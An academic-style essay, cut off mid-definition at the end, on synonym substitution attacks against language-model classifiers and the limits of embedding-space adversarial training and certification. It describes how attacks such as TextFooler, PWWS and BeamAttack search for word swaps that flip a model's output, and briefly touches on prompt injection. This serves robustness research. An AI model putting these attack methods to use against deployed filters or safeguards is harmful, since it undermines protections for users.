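# Synonym substitution and the limits of embedding-space defences for language models

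## Words, vectors and the defences that work on vectors

A synonym substitution attack replaces words in a text with others of similar meaning. The text reads much the same to a person, but a language model, or a classifier built on one, treats it differently. The attack matters wherever a model's output has consequences, such as in a spam filter, a toxicity detector or a chatbot that ought to refuse certain requests. A language model first turns text into lists of numbers (vectors), and many defences work at this level, by training the model, proving something about it or screening its inputs. Because the attacker changes words, these defences help only as far as protection for vectors extends to words, which depends largely on geometry.

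### From words to an output

A tokeniser cuts a text, such as the short film review "a dull but honest film", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. Each word in this review is probably one token, but a rarer word might break into two or three. The model then looks up each token's vector, called its token embedding, in a table with one vector for every vocabulary entry. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) write this table as a matrix with one column per token, so embedding a text means copying out the columns for its tokens in order. The word "dull" gets the same column whatever words surround it.

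Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, built a classifier for IMDB film reviews, which averaged 239 words, and represented each word as a vector of 256 numbers. A recurrent network processed the vectors in order, updating a running state after each one, and a small final layer turned the last state into a probability for each label, positive or negative. Such a classifier would take our five-word review as 1,280 numbers and output two, perhaps 0.7 for negative and 0.3 for positive. Replacing "dull" with "tedious" would change only 256 of the 1,280 input numbers.

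A sentence encoder, by contrast, maps the whole text to a single vector, and its designers train it to place sentences of similar meaning close together. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) placed a small classifier on top of such an encoder, so that the system computes the vector E(s) of a sentence s and then classifies it. Because the encoder combines all the words to compute E(s), changing one word can shift every coordinate. Recovering text from a vector is also harder. Each column of the lookup table corresponds to a known token, but an arbitrary point in the encoder's output space doesn't identify a particular sentence, and usually no sentence maps to it.

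### Perturbation regions and adversarial training

The defences come from research on images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an adversarial example as an input that the model misclassifies even though it is very close to a correctly classified one. A norm measures this closeness as the length of the difference between two vectors. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. All the points within a distance ε of a given vector form a ball of radius ε, which under the ℓ∞ norm is a cube with sides of length 2ε.

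A defence can also use a box, or hyper-rectangle, which has its own lower and upper limit in each coordinate and so can be wide in one direction and thin in another. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, but the computation needed to construct it for p points in m dimensions grows as p^(m/2). One of the datasets of Casadio and colleagues holds 3,400 ways of asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. Their classifier accepts vectors of 30 dimensions, for which the formula gives about 10^53. A box needs only the smallest and largest value in each coordinate, so most defences use balls and boxes. The set of vectors on which a defence trains or certifies, whatever its shape, is its perturbation region, written S(x) for an input x.

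The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the embeddings. Miyato and colleagues noticed that a model could make any perturbation of fixed size harmless by learning very large embeddings, so they normalised the embeddings to prevent this. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) instead sets ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average magnitude of a model's token embeddings. Values of ε from different papers are therefore seldom directly comparable.

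Adversarial training puts the region to use. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, training solves this problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over z in S(x) of L(θ, z, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is an attack, a search for the point in the region with the highest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model trains on these worst points instead of the original ones. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of any substantial size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step that raises the loss, returns to the region if the step has left it, and repeats. Their best networks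 were 89% accurate on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 46% accurate on small colour photographs (CIFAR10) against the strongest attacks they tried.

### Empirical defences and certificates

The qualification "that they tried" matters because a gradient search returns one bad point, and there may be a worse one nearby. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random places in the region for each of five images, and the final losses were tightly bunched. They read this as evidence that gradient methods will not find anything much worse, but conceded that isolated worse points could exist. A defence supported this way is empirical, meaning that it has survived the attacks tried so far. As the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes, adding adversarial examples to the training data offers no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

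A certificate is a proof that the model's output stays the same at every point of a stated set, even though the set contains infinitely many points. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest radius at which the model's answer changes, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The gap between these bounds can be wide.

A missing certificate is therefore poor evidence of a weakness. Casadio and colleagues ran two verifiers (programs that look for such proofs) on a network that recognises medical questions. Each box enclosed one question and copies of it in which a letter was doubled. ERAN, an incomplete verifier that can return only "proved" or "unknown", proved 48.71% of the boxes safe. Marabou, a complete verifier designed to prove or disprove each case, proved 66.83%. At least 18% of the boxes were therefore safe even though ERAN did not prove it. Probabilistic certificates are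 weaker than these proofs because they have a chance of being wrong, typically around 0.01%.

However good the proof, it stops at the edge of S(x). About a point just outside, it implies nothing.

### From images to text

Why did anyone carry the image recipe over to text? The reason is largely computational. A pixel can grow slightly brighter, and the loss changes slightly in response, so a gradient exists and the search has a direction to follow. There is no word a thousandth of the way from "dull" to "tedious". Miyato and colleagues put the point in terms of one-hot vectors, which represent a word as a single 1 among thousands of 0s and which allow no infinitesimal change. They moved the perturbation to the embeddings, where the loss does have a gradient, and used a single step:

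r = −ε g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label. The step r travels a distance ε in the direction in which that probability falls fastest, and one backward pass through the network suffices to find it. A variant that needs no labels cut the error on IMDB reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%, and all the adversarial variants beat random noise.

They offered this method as a remedy for overfitting. It was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", they argued, because the perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Researchers later revived it as a defence, in large part because it needs far less computation than searching over texts. If an attacker has five options at each of 20 positions in a text, there are 5^20 possible texts, about 95 trillion, and no gradient leads from one to the next.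 Attacks on text therefore rely on heuristic search, and the search method used in R2D2, an earlier scheme for adversarial training on text, needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to build one attack. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced that search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. By their count, R2D2 uses about 128.5 times as much computation as their method for each adversarial example, and 299 times as much for the whole training run.

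They also report that models trained in this way resist attacks made of real text, which makes the saving in computation interesting. The result does not hold everywhere. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material which a model processes), tried six configurations of embedding-space training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attacks then succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after the same kind of training on fixed texts. Its later experiments returned to textual attacks, partly because real attackers supply text. The two papers studied different attacks and used different baselines, so neither refutes the other, but needing less computation does not by itself show that vectors are the right thing to train on.

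Text poses a deeper difficulty that images do not. Changing every pixel of a photograph slightly produces another, somewhat noisier photograph, so a region of pixel vectors is a region of images, practically all of which an attacker could submit. Texts, however, are isolated points in a continuous space. The small model BERT-tiny has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows about 2.6 × 10^22 five-token texts, but almost every vector around them belongs to no text. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) makes the same observation about the method of Miyato and colleagues, which produces perturbed embeddings that typically match no word in the dictionary.

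*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the distance from each token embedding in BERT-tiny to its nearest neighbour under the ℓ∞ norm. The median is 0.106, and the closest pair in the vocabulary is 0.030 apart. The paper's proofs cover a radius of about 0.001, one thirtieth of that smallest distance, so the region they cover around a text contains no other text. The paper acknowledges that it addresses attackers who perturb vectors continuously, not those who exchange words. Its proofs are useful against an attacker who can write directly into the embedding layer, but not against one who replaces words with synonyms.

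Sentence encoders do little better. Casadio and colleagues drew cubes with ε = 0.005 around the embeddings of 989 medical questions, and the verifier ERAN proved 97.86% of the cubes safe. They then generated 11,209 misspelt, reordered or reworded versions of the questions, and only ten fell inside a cube. In 30 dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.01 has a volume of just 10^-60. They call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless", and use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it should represent.

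The natural remedy is to enlarge the region to include the substitution set, which is every text an attacker can reach by swapping words for permitted synonyms. But a larger region is harder to certify and includes more vectors that no text produces. It may also include texts with a different meaning. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline embeddings, "bad" was among the nearest neighbours of "good" because the two adjectives appear beside the same nouns.

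### Three families of defence

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts the defences for text into adversarial training, certification and "perturbation control", which includes detecting altered inputs. Each has a version that works on embeddings, and the difference between images and text causes a different problem for each.

Certification methods try to prove that a model's label stays the same for every input in a given set. Interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate through the network, layer by layer, and checks whether the output bounds allow only one label. It is fast, but the bounds loosen with each layer, and in networks of more than about ten layers they are often too loose to prove anything useful. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it can handle much larger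 models. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and derives a probabilistic certificate from the vote. Either method protects against an attacker only if the certified set contains the texts that the attacker can write.

Adversarial training provides no proof of robustness, but it scales to larger models. Xhonneux and colleagues applied the embedding-space version, continuous adversarial training, to generative models with two to seven billion parameters. The training can help even when the attacker's texts lie outside the region it covers, if what the model learns inside that region also holds outside it, which has to be tested by experiment.

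Detection by similarity can work without changing the model. The detector computes the embedding of an incoming text, compares it with stored embeddings, usually by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and flags the text if the score crosses a threshold. The stored embeddings can come from known attacks, in which case the detector flags high scores, or from ordinary traffic, in which case it flags low scores. Either way, the threshold divides the embedding space into flagged and unflagged regions, and an attacker succeeds with any rewording that keeps the meaning and falls in the unflagged region.

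## What counts as a meaning-preserving substitution

A defence against word substitution first needs a definition of which substitutions count. For each word w, a synonym set Syn(w) lists the replacements that an attacker may use. The substitution set T(x) contains every text made by keeping each word of x or replacing it with a member of its synonym set. In the earlier review "a dull but honest film", suppose that "dull" may become "tedious" or "boring", "film" may become "movie", and the other words cannot change. T(x) then has 3 × 2 = 6 members, including the original.

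The attacker's problem is

maximise over x′ in T(x): L(θ, x′, y)

This is the inner maximum of adversarial training, with a finite list of texts, T(x), in place of the region S(x). A model is robust at x if it gives the right answer for every member of T(x).

### How large the set is

If a text x has n replaceable words with k1, k2, …, kn synonyms, T(x) has (1 + k1)(1 + k2)…(1 + kn) members. Ten replaceable words with eight synonyms each give 9^10, or about 3.5 billion texts, and a classifier that reads a thousand texts a second would need 40 days to read them all. Attacks often limit how many words may change. A limit of two changes would cut the 3.5 billion to 2,961, but even with this limit the number grows quickly as texts get longer.

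In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) estimated that an average IMDB review, with 242 words of which 97 had synonyms, has a substitution set T(x) of 2.27 × 10^64 texts. They seem to have calculated this without applying their own limit, which let an attacker change up to 10% of the words. With the limit, the same averages give about 10^37 texts, still far too many to test. They therefore searched the set, allowing each attack 2,000 model evaluations, and counted a text as safe if the attacks found no failure. The resulting "robust accuracy" is an upper bound on the true figure. For the single-sentence film reviews in the SST-2 dataset, T(x) had about 28 members on average, few enough to test them all.

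### Where synonym sets come from

WordNet, a lexical database of English, groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of "I highly recommend it". In this sentence, "recommend" belongs with "commend". In another sense, to push for something, it belongs with "urge" and "advocate". PWWS, a widely used attack from 2019, combines the sets for all of a word's senses, so it would accept "I highly urge it".

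Other attacks choose a word's substitutes from its nearest neighbours among word vectors. Ordinary vectors can place opposites close together, so these attacks use vectors adjusted after training to draw known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart. This deals with opposites but not with multiple senses, because a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler, an attack that considers the 50 nearest neighbours, changed "surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

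A masked language model, such as BERT, is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, and an attack can use its top predictions as replacements. Because these predictions depend on the rest of the sentence, the results tend to read well. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found such swaps much more readable than swaps chosen by following a gradient. But a word can fit the sentence and still change its meaning, as when "funny" replaces "dull" in "a dull but honest film".

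Near-synonyms also differ in strength, and none of these sources reliably separates weak words from strong ones. Whether this does harm depends on the task. Changing "good" to "superb" leaves a positive review positive, but it might raise the rating from three stars to five. Morris and colleagues describe a classifier that has to tell modern English from Shakespearean English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

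A substitution can also break a sentence's grammar. WordNet lists words in their base form, so an attack that uses it has to inflect them to fit the sentence. A word's nearest neighbours among the adjusted vectors are often other forms of the same word. TextFooler, for example, turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick". Masked models have an advantage because they learn from whole sentences which form a gap requires.

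### Counting the real synonyms

Chiang and Lee used WordNet to check how often these methods supply a real synonym, with software to identify the sense of each original word. They first examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier that sorts news items by topic, in which PWWS had replaced 26,600 words. Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the original word's sense, while 75% were synonyms in some other sense and about 4% were different forms of the original word.

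For the remaining methods, they examined the candidate replacements before filtering. Each method proposed 30 per word, and the breakdown below is for the average set. The masked model appears twice because an attack can either hide the original word from it or leave the word visible.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Everything else |
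|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| Masked model, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| Masked model, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Right-sense synonyms made up less than 1% of the candidates from each of these methods. The figures are low partly because of how they were measured. WordNet divides senses finely, so a synonym from a neighbouring sense may work well, and the software that assigned the senses will have made mistakes. Human judges also didn't check the "everything else" column, which could include good replacements that WordNet doesn't list. But even if the true share were ten times higher, most of the candidates would still be unusable.

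Attacks filter their candidates, and Chiang and Lee also tested the usual filters. One filter, which compares the vectors of the old and new words, separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, scoring 0.980 on a scale where 1 is perfect and they put random guessing at 0.5. It scored only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.433 against other forms of the same word, so a stricter threshold discards real synonyms and keeps the ungrammatical forms.

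Another filter uses a sentence encoder to compare the sentence before and after a swap. The similarity stayed above roughly 0.80 even when up to ten words were replaced with random common ones, and many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Both filters measure meaning by the closeness between vectors, and embedding-space defences rely on the same measure. A grammar checker also performed poorly, reporting 0.97 errors per item after Chiang and Lee corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs in each of 1,039 correct news items.

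### Did the attacks preserve meaning?

If many of the replacements change the meaning, published attacks may be weaker evidence that models are fragile than their success rates suggest. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made this objection most forcefully in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They showed crowd workers single replacements in short passages and asked whether the meaning was preserved. The share of replacements with an average rating above "somewhat agree" was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, and 7% and 3% for two attacks based on masked language models.

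An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every replacement was valid. If a share p of replacements is valid and replacements are independent, an attack that changes i words is valid with probability p^i. With p = 0.24, the probability for three changes is 1.4%. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks were invalid. Replacements in the same text are not in fact independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that the estimate therefore understates the share of invalid attacks, since people who see several changes at once are less likely to accept them all.

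The standard is still strict, because a replacement can change the meaning of a phrase without changing the label of the text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured the two separately. They asked 378 people to judge short reviews altered by nine attacks. Participants gave the correct label, positive or negative, to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly below the originals, although participants rated its preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. The figure was lowest for BAE and CLARE, two attacks based on masked language models, at 55.4% each, which is close to chance.

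TextFooler does very badly if a valid attack must preserve the meaning of every phrase, but fairly well if the attack only has to preserve the correct label. I think the label is the better test for a classifier, because a classifier that marks a clumsy but plainly negative review as positive has still made a mistake.

Whether readers notice the changes is a separate question. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected that a computer was involved in 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals, whereas *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) found that readers struggled to spot synonym swaps in academic papers even after a warning. Noticeable changes matter much more in a phishing email, which has to fool a person, than in a request to a chatbot, which a person may never read.

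### What remains after stricter filtering

Morris and colleagues tried to repair TextFooler by adding a grammar checker and using human ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds. They raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9 and required 0.98 between sentences. Judges then agreed on average that the altered texts kept their meaning, but the attack's success rate across five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Chiang and Lee later found that many of the remaining successful attacks only changed a verb's form, which the grammar checker had missed. In a similar example from the paper by Morris and colleagues, BERT's classification of a review changed from negative to positive when "film" became "films". The two words are not synonyms, but the changed classification is still a real error by the model.

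Ivgi and Berant set out to build a substitution set that people would accept. They had noticed that TextFooler's set allowed "compelling" to become "unconvincing", which reverses the verdict of a review. They started from a smaller synonym dictionary and kept a replacement only if it passed these checks:

- It had the same part of speech as the original word.
- It did not make the text much less predictable to GPT-2, an older language model (they allowed a rise of about 25% in perplexity, a measure of the model's surprise).
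- It kept the surrounding 15 words at a similarity of at least 0.7 according to a sentence encoder.

An attacker could change at most a tenth of the words. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the attacker also could not change words in the passage that appeared in the question.

They then asked 25 graduate students to classify original texts, random members of T(x), and texts from their strongest attack. If T(x) preserves labels, people should do about equally well on all three kinds of text. The table compares the students' percentage accuracy with that of the models before and under attack.

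| Dataset | People, original | People, random member | People, attacked | Model, original | Model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 91.9 | 80.5 |
| IMDB | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 93.4 | 41.2 |
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 91.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 50.0 |

On IMDB the students lost two points and the model lost 52. The study was small, with 50 IMDB reviews and two annotators for each version. It tested labels, not finer shades of meaning, and used a sentence encoder of the kind that Chiang and Lee distrust. But invalid texts can hardly account for a gap that large. Hauser and colleagues' objection discredits many individual attacks, but it doesn't show that models are robust.

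The disagreement over how much vulnerability remains comes largely from the choice of T(x). On IMDB, TextFooler fooled BERT on 85% of the reviews it had classified correctly, the repaired version of TextFooler on 14%, and the attacks of Ivgi and Berant on about 56%. These studies also used different searches, but Morris and colleagues separated the two influences. On short film reviews, their stricter constraints cut the success rate of the same search from 91.1% to 10.6%. Under the original constraints, switching to a search that needed much more computation raised the success rate by less than four percentage points. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) also found that attacks on large language models succeeded more often when more changes, or more synonyms per word, were permitted.

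### Validity checks since 2025

Newer attacks can still change a text's meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) used a masked language model to rewrite texts and also allowed words to be deleted. On fact-checking data, their attack fooled a hardened classifier almost every time, with an automatic similarity score of 0.84 out of 1. Human judges reviewed a sample of the fact-checking texts and found that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The deletions probably explain much of the nonsense. Meaning is also easier to change in factual claims than in film reviews, because altering one noun can make a true claim false.

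*AtomEval* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the rewritten claim passes a separate check of its factual content. Some apparent weaknesses shrank sharply under this rule. Filtering for similarity and fluency instead often left the success rate much closer to the unfiltered rate.

Whether a substitution counts as meaning-preserving also depends on what is being checked. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) reports that at least 92% of its altered texts were "fluent and topically faithful", based on three people's judgements of 300 pairs. A film review would pass that test even if "compelling" were changed to "unconvincing". *Brittlebench* (2026) more usefully checks whether the altered question still has the same expected answer. This extends label preservation to models that write their answers, though the changes it checks are mostly typing errors and split words, not synonyms.

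Automatic judges are improving, but people still have to check them. In *D-Judge* (2026), annotators compared 100 rewritten chatbot answers with the originals. Embedding similarity matched their judgements less well than a test of whether each text logically implies the other, and they accepted 90% of the rewrites that passed this test. *perturber* (2026) uses a large language model to judge whether two texts mean the same, and also measures how many characters differ, because a judge can easily approve two texts that are nearly identical.

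*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) still tests robustness by replacing random words with WordNet synonyms, on the grounds that this largely preserves meaning. Given what Chiang and Lee found in PWWS, that assumption needs checking for each word sense.

### Declaring T(x) for a guarantee

A certificate covers only the substitutions in T(x), so "robust to synonym substitution" means little until the defender states the synonym sets, the filter and the limit on changes.

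The set T(x) is too wide if it contains both the review with "compelling" and the one with "unconvincing". A certificate over this set proves that the model gives both reviews the same label, so the model must be wrong about one of them. A model trained to be certified over such sets has to learn to ignore words that determine the correct label.

A set can also be too narrow, leaving out substitutions that an attacker is free to use. The 28 variants of an average SST-2 sentence are far fewer than a fluent writer could produce, and Ivgi and Berant accepted that they had over-constrained their set to keep it valid. Replacing words one for one also excludes phrases, so "hard going" can't replace "dull".

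Making the substitution set too large or too small affects tests and proofs differently. A certificate for a large set also holds for every smaller set inside it, so a few invalid texts do not invalidate the proof, although they make it harder to obtain and may reduce accuracy. An attack found in a large set may be absent from a smaller one, so invalid texts directly inflate a measured success rate. An evaluator who wants to show that a model is fragile should therefore use a strict set that people have checked, while a defender who wants to guarantee safety needs a set that includes as many texts as possible without changing the correct label.

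## How far a synonym moves a representation

A defence that works on vectors needs the words in a synonym set to have similar vectors, but words with similar meanings often don't. In a model's embedding table, opposites can be close together while near-synonyms are far apart. How far a swap moves the input also depends on how the tokeniser splits the words.

### Why opposites end up close together

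Most word vectors are learned from the contexts in which words occur. Training relies on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, and gives similar vectors to words that share contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) points out that opposites share contexts too. For example, "expensive" and "inexpensive" both fit naturally in "The hotel was ...", so the rest of the sentence doesn't distinguish them. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west", and the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" are, in order, "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". A region around "expensive" wide enough to include "costly" therefore also includes "cheaper".

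Synonyms can also end up far apart. SimLex-999 is a collection of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning alone. Mrkšić and colleagues compared these rankings with those from Paragram, a set of word vectors already trained using a database of paraphrases. The vectors placed "dumb" and "dense", and "strength" and "might", among the 200 least similar pairs, but people ranked both pairs at least 500 places higher. This is probably because each word has one vector for all its uses, and "dense" describes a forest more often than a person, while "might" is usually a verb.

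### What counter-fitting changes

Counter-fitting takes finished vectors and adjusts them with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two vectors as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which gives 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. If d is the original distance between two words and d′ the distance after adjustment, the method looks for new vectors that minimise the sum of these penalties:

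- for each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d′)
- for each synonym pair, d′
- for each pair of words that started as close neighbours (d up to 0.2), max(0, d′ − d)

Suppose that "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine of 0.7, and "expensive" and "costly" with 0.75. The antonym pair adds a penalty of 0.7, which falls to zero once the vectors are at right angles, while the synonym pair adds 0.25, which falls to zero only when the vectors point in the same direction. A separate penalty on neighbours that drift apart preserves most of the information the vectors gained from their original training on text.

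The adjustment used 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs and took less than two minutes on a laptop. The nearest neighbours of "expensive" became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The correlation with the human ranking in SimLex-999 rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram. Antonyms raised GloVe's score more than synonyms did. WordNet antonyms alone raised it to 0.52, while synonyms from the paraphrase database alone raised it only to 0.46.

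Counter-fitting fixed only eight of the 17 worst errors that Mrkšić and colleagues report for Paragram. Five of those eight pairs appeared in neither the synonym list nor the antonym list, so the adjustment does spread to other words, but "dumb" and "dense" stayed too far apart. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) points out that counter-fitting pulls a pair together or pushes it apart regardless of where this leaves the pair relative to other words. Attract-Repel, the successor to counter-fitting, adjusts each pair relative to other words that serve as negative examples.

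The more important limitation for a defender is that the defended model usually doesn't use counter-fitted vectors. TextFooler picks its replacements from a counter-fitted table, but the model under attack looks them up in its own unadjusted table. Two words with almost identical vectors in the first table can be far apart in the second. A developer could build a classifier directly on counter-fitted vectors, which would bring the listed synonyms closer together at its input. This is harder with a pretrained language model, because its later layers have adapted to the original table and would need retraining.

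### Distances in real lookup tables

The earlier figures for BERT-tiny, a median distance of 0.106 from a token to its nearest neighbour and a minimum of 0.030, are distances in the model's own embedding table. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also reports that only a tenth of the 30,522 tokens have a neighbour within 0.072, and that another tenth have none within 0.134. Most tokens therefore have no very close neighbour, which suggests that the table does not hold synonyms in tight clusters. A token's nearest neighbour may not be a synonym, so these distances are lower limits on how far a one-token synonym swap moves the input.

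The paper's larger certified radius, 0.002, would have to be more than 50 times as large to reach even the nearest neighbour of a typical token. At 0.002, the method certified the label of 95 out of 100 film-review sentences, but the certified regions contain no other text.

The same paper shows that real rewording is a much harder test. It examined two of BERT-tiny's attention heads, components that weight the tokens of a text against one another. Both heads passed every check within the small ball. The paper then replaced the ball with a region spanning five paraphrases of a sentence and checked whether a head always gave the most weight to the same token. Depending on the sentence, it proved this in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and in 0% to 57% for the other.

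Larger models have a few pairs of tokens with very close embeddings, but these pairs are rarely synonyms. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) plotted a histogram of the ℓ2 distances between token embeddings. Their examples of close pairs include the same word with and without a leading space, which most tokenisers treat as separate tokens, and special tokens such as punctuation marks. They conclude that only a small fraction of all possible substitutions have a negligible effect on the output.

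Chen and colleagues also estimate how much movement a model can tolerate. They observe that moderate random noise in a model's weights hardly affects its behaviour, and they treat a change in a token embedding as if it were a change in the weights. Suppose that a model with noise of standard deviation σ in its weights handles a prompt safely with probability p, and that an attacker substitutes k tokens, moving their embeddings by distances d1, …, dk. Their bound keeps the probability of a safe answer above one half as long as

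√(d1² + … + dk²) < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For the safety behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, they use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The allowance is then 0.003 × 1.28, or about 0.0038, for all the substitutions together. Four substitutions of equal size use up twice as much of it as one does. They call this a heuristic analysis because it considers only the model's first layer.

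These ℓ2 distances can't be compared directly with the BERT-tiny figures, which use the maximum norm. BERT-tiny's vectors have 128 coordinates, so two tokens whose largest difference in any coordinate is 0.106 may have an ℓ2 distance anywhere from 0.106 to 1.2. But in both cases, the tolerance researchers could prove or estimate is far smaller than the shift caused by an ordinary change of word.

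### When the number of tokens changes

So far each substitution has exchanged one token for another, but a synonym can also change the number of tokens. Suppose the tokeniser keeps "dull" whole but splits "tedious" into "ted" and "ious". Replacing "dull" with "tedious" in the review "a dull but honest film" then lengthens it from five tokens to six. With 256 numbers per token, the input grows from 1,280 numbers to 1,536. Inputs of different sizes cannot be subtracted from each other, so the distance between these two is undefined.

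The perturbation region used by Xhonneux and colleagues shows what this means for a defence. For a prompt of n tokens it allows any perturbation of the form

δ = (δ1, …, δn), with ‖δi‖ ≤ ε for every i

The original prompt fixes the number of vectors, n. Increasing ε lets each vector move further but doesn't add any vectors, so the six-token review lies outside the region however large ε is.

Padding the shorter text with an empty token makes the subtraction possible but not very useful. If the padding goes at the end, "ted" lines up with "dull", "ious" with "but", "but" with "honest", "honest" with "film", and "film" with the padding, so one swapped word changes five of the six positions. In a long review, a swap near the beginning would displace almost everything after it. Padding placed directly after "dull" would keep the later words aligned, but the defender would have to reserve an empty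 slot after every word that has a longer synonym.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that changes to individual letters also tend to change the number of tokens in a prompt. It avoids the problem by perturbing the tokens directly, which keeps the length constant, but an attacker who types ordinary words has no reason to do the same. Chen and colleagues' bound likewise excludes edits that greatly change the token count.

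A text's token count can change without changing a model's behaviour much. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested the effect of token count separately by splitting the same text in different ways. In their example, "revolution" can be one token, four tokens or ten single letters. They gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten worked examples of each task, then asked it questions split into about four times the usual number of tokens. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 72.3% on questions about the letters inside words, and by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points on six more general benchmarks.

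Unusual splits can have a larger effect. A smaller Llama model that Steger and colleagues had fine-tuned only on standard splits lost 29.8% of its accuracy on unusual ones, and fine-tuning on randomly split text made it much more robust. The model can thus still answer correctly when an altered text falls outside every region of fixed length, but the defender has no guarantee that it will.

### Sentence encoders and the selective gap

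Sentence encoders avoid the problem of token counts because they produce a vector of the same size for every text. Their vectors also tend to move less under synonym swaps, because developers often train the encoders on paraphrases, and a synonym swap is among the mildest forms of paraphrase.

Many encoders scale their vectors to length 1, so a Euclidean distance D between two vectors corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − D²/2. Because D is squared, a distance that can look substantial corresponds to only a small drop in similarity. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.995, and a distance of 0.2 gives 0.98.

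Small movements are desirable only if changes in meaning cause larger ones. An encoder that gave every text the same vector would be perfectly stable under synonym swaps and also useless. To measure both properties, Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, starts from two finite lists of altered versions of a text x. The list G_inv(x) contains edits that preserve the meaning, such as synonym swaps, and G_sig(x) contains edits that change it, such as negations or different names. With E(x) for the encoder's vector, the definitions are:

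R_inv² = the maximum over x′ in G_inv(x) of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖²

R_sig² = the minimum over x′ in G_sig(x) of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖²

Δ² = R_sig² − R_inv²

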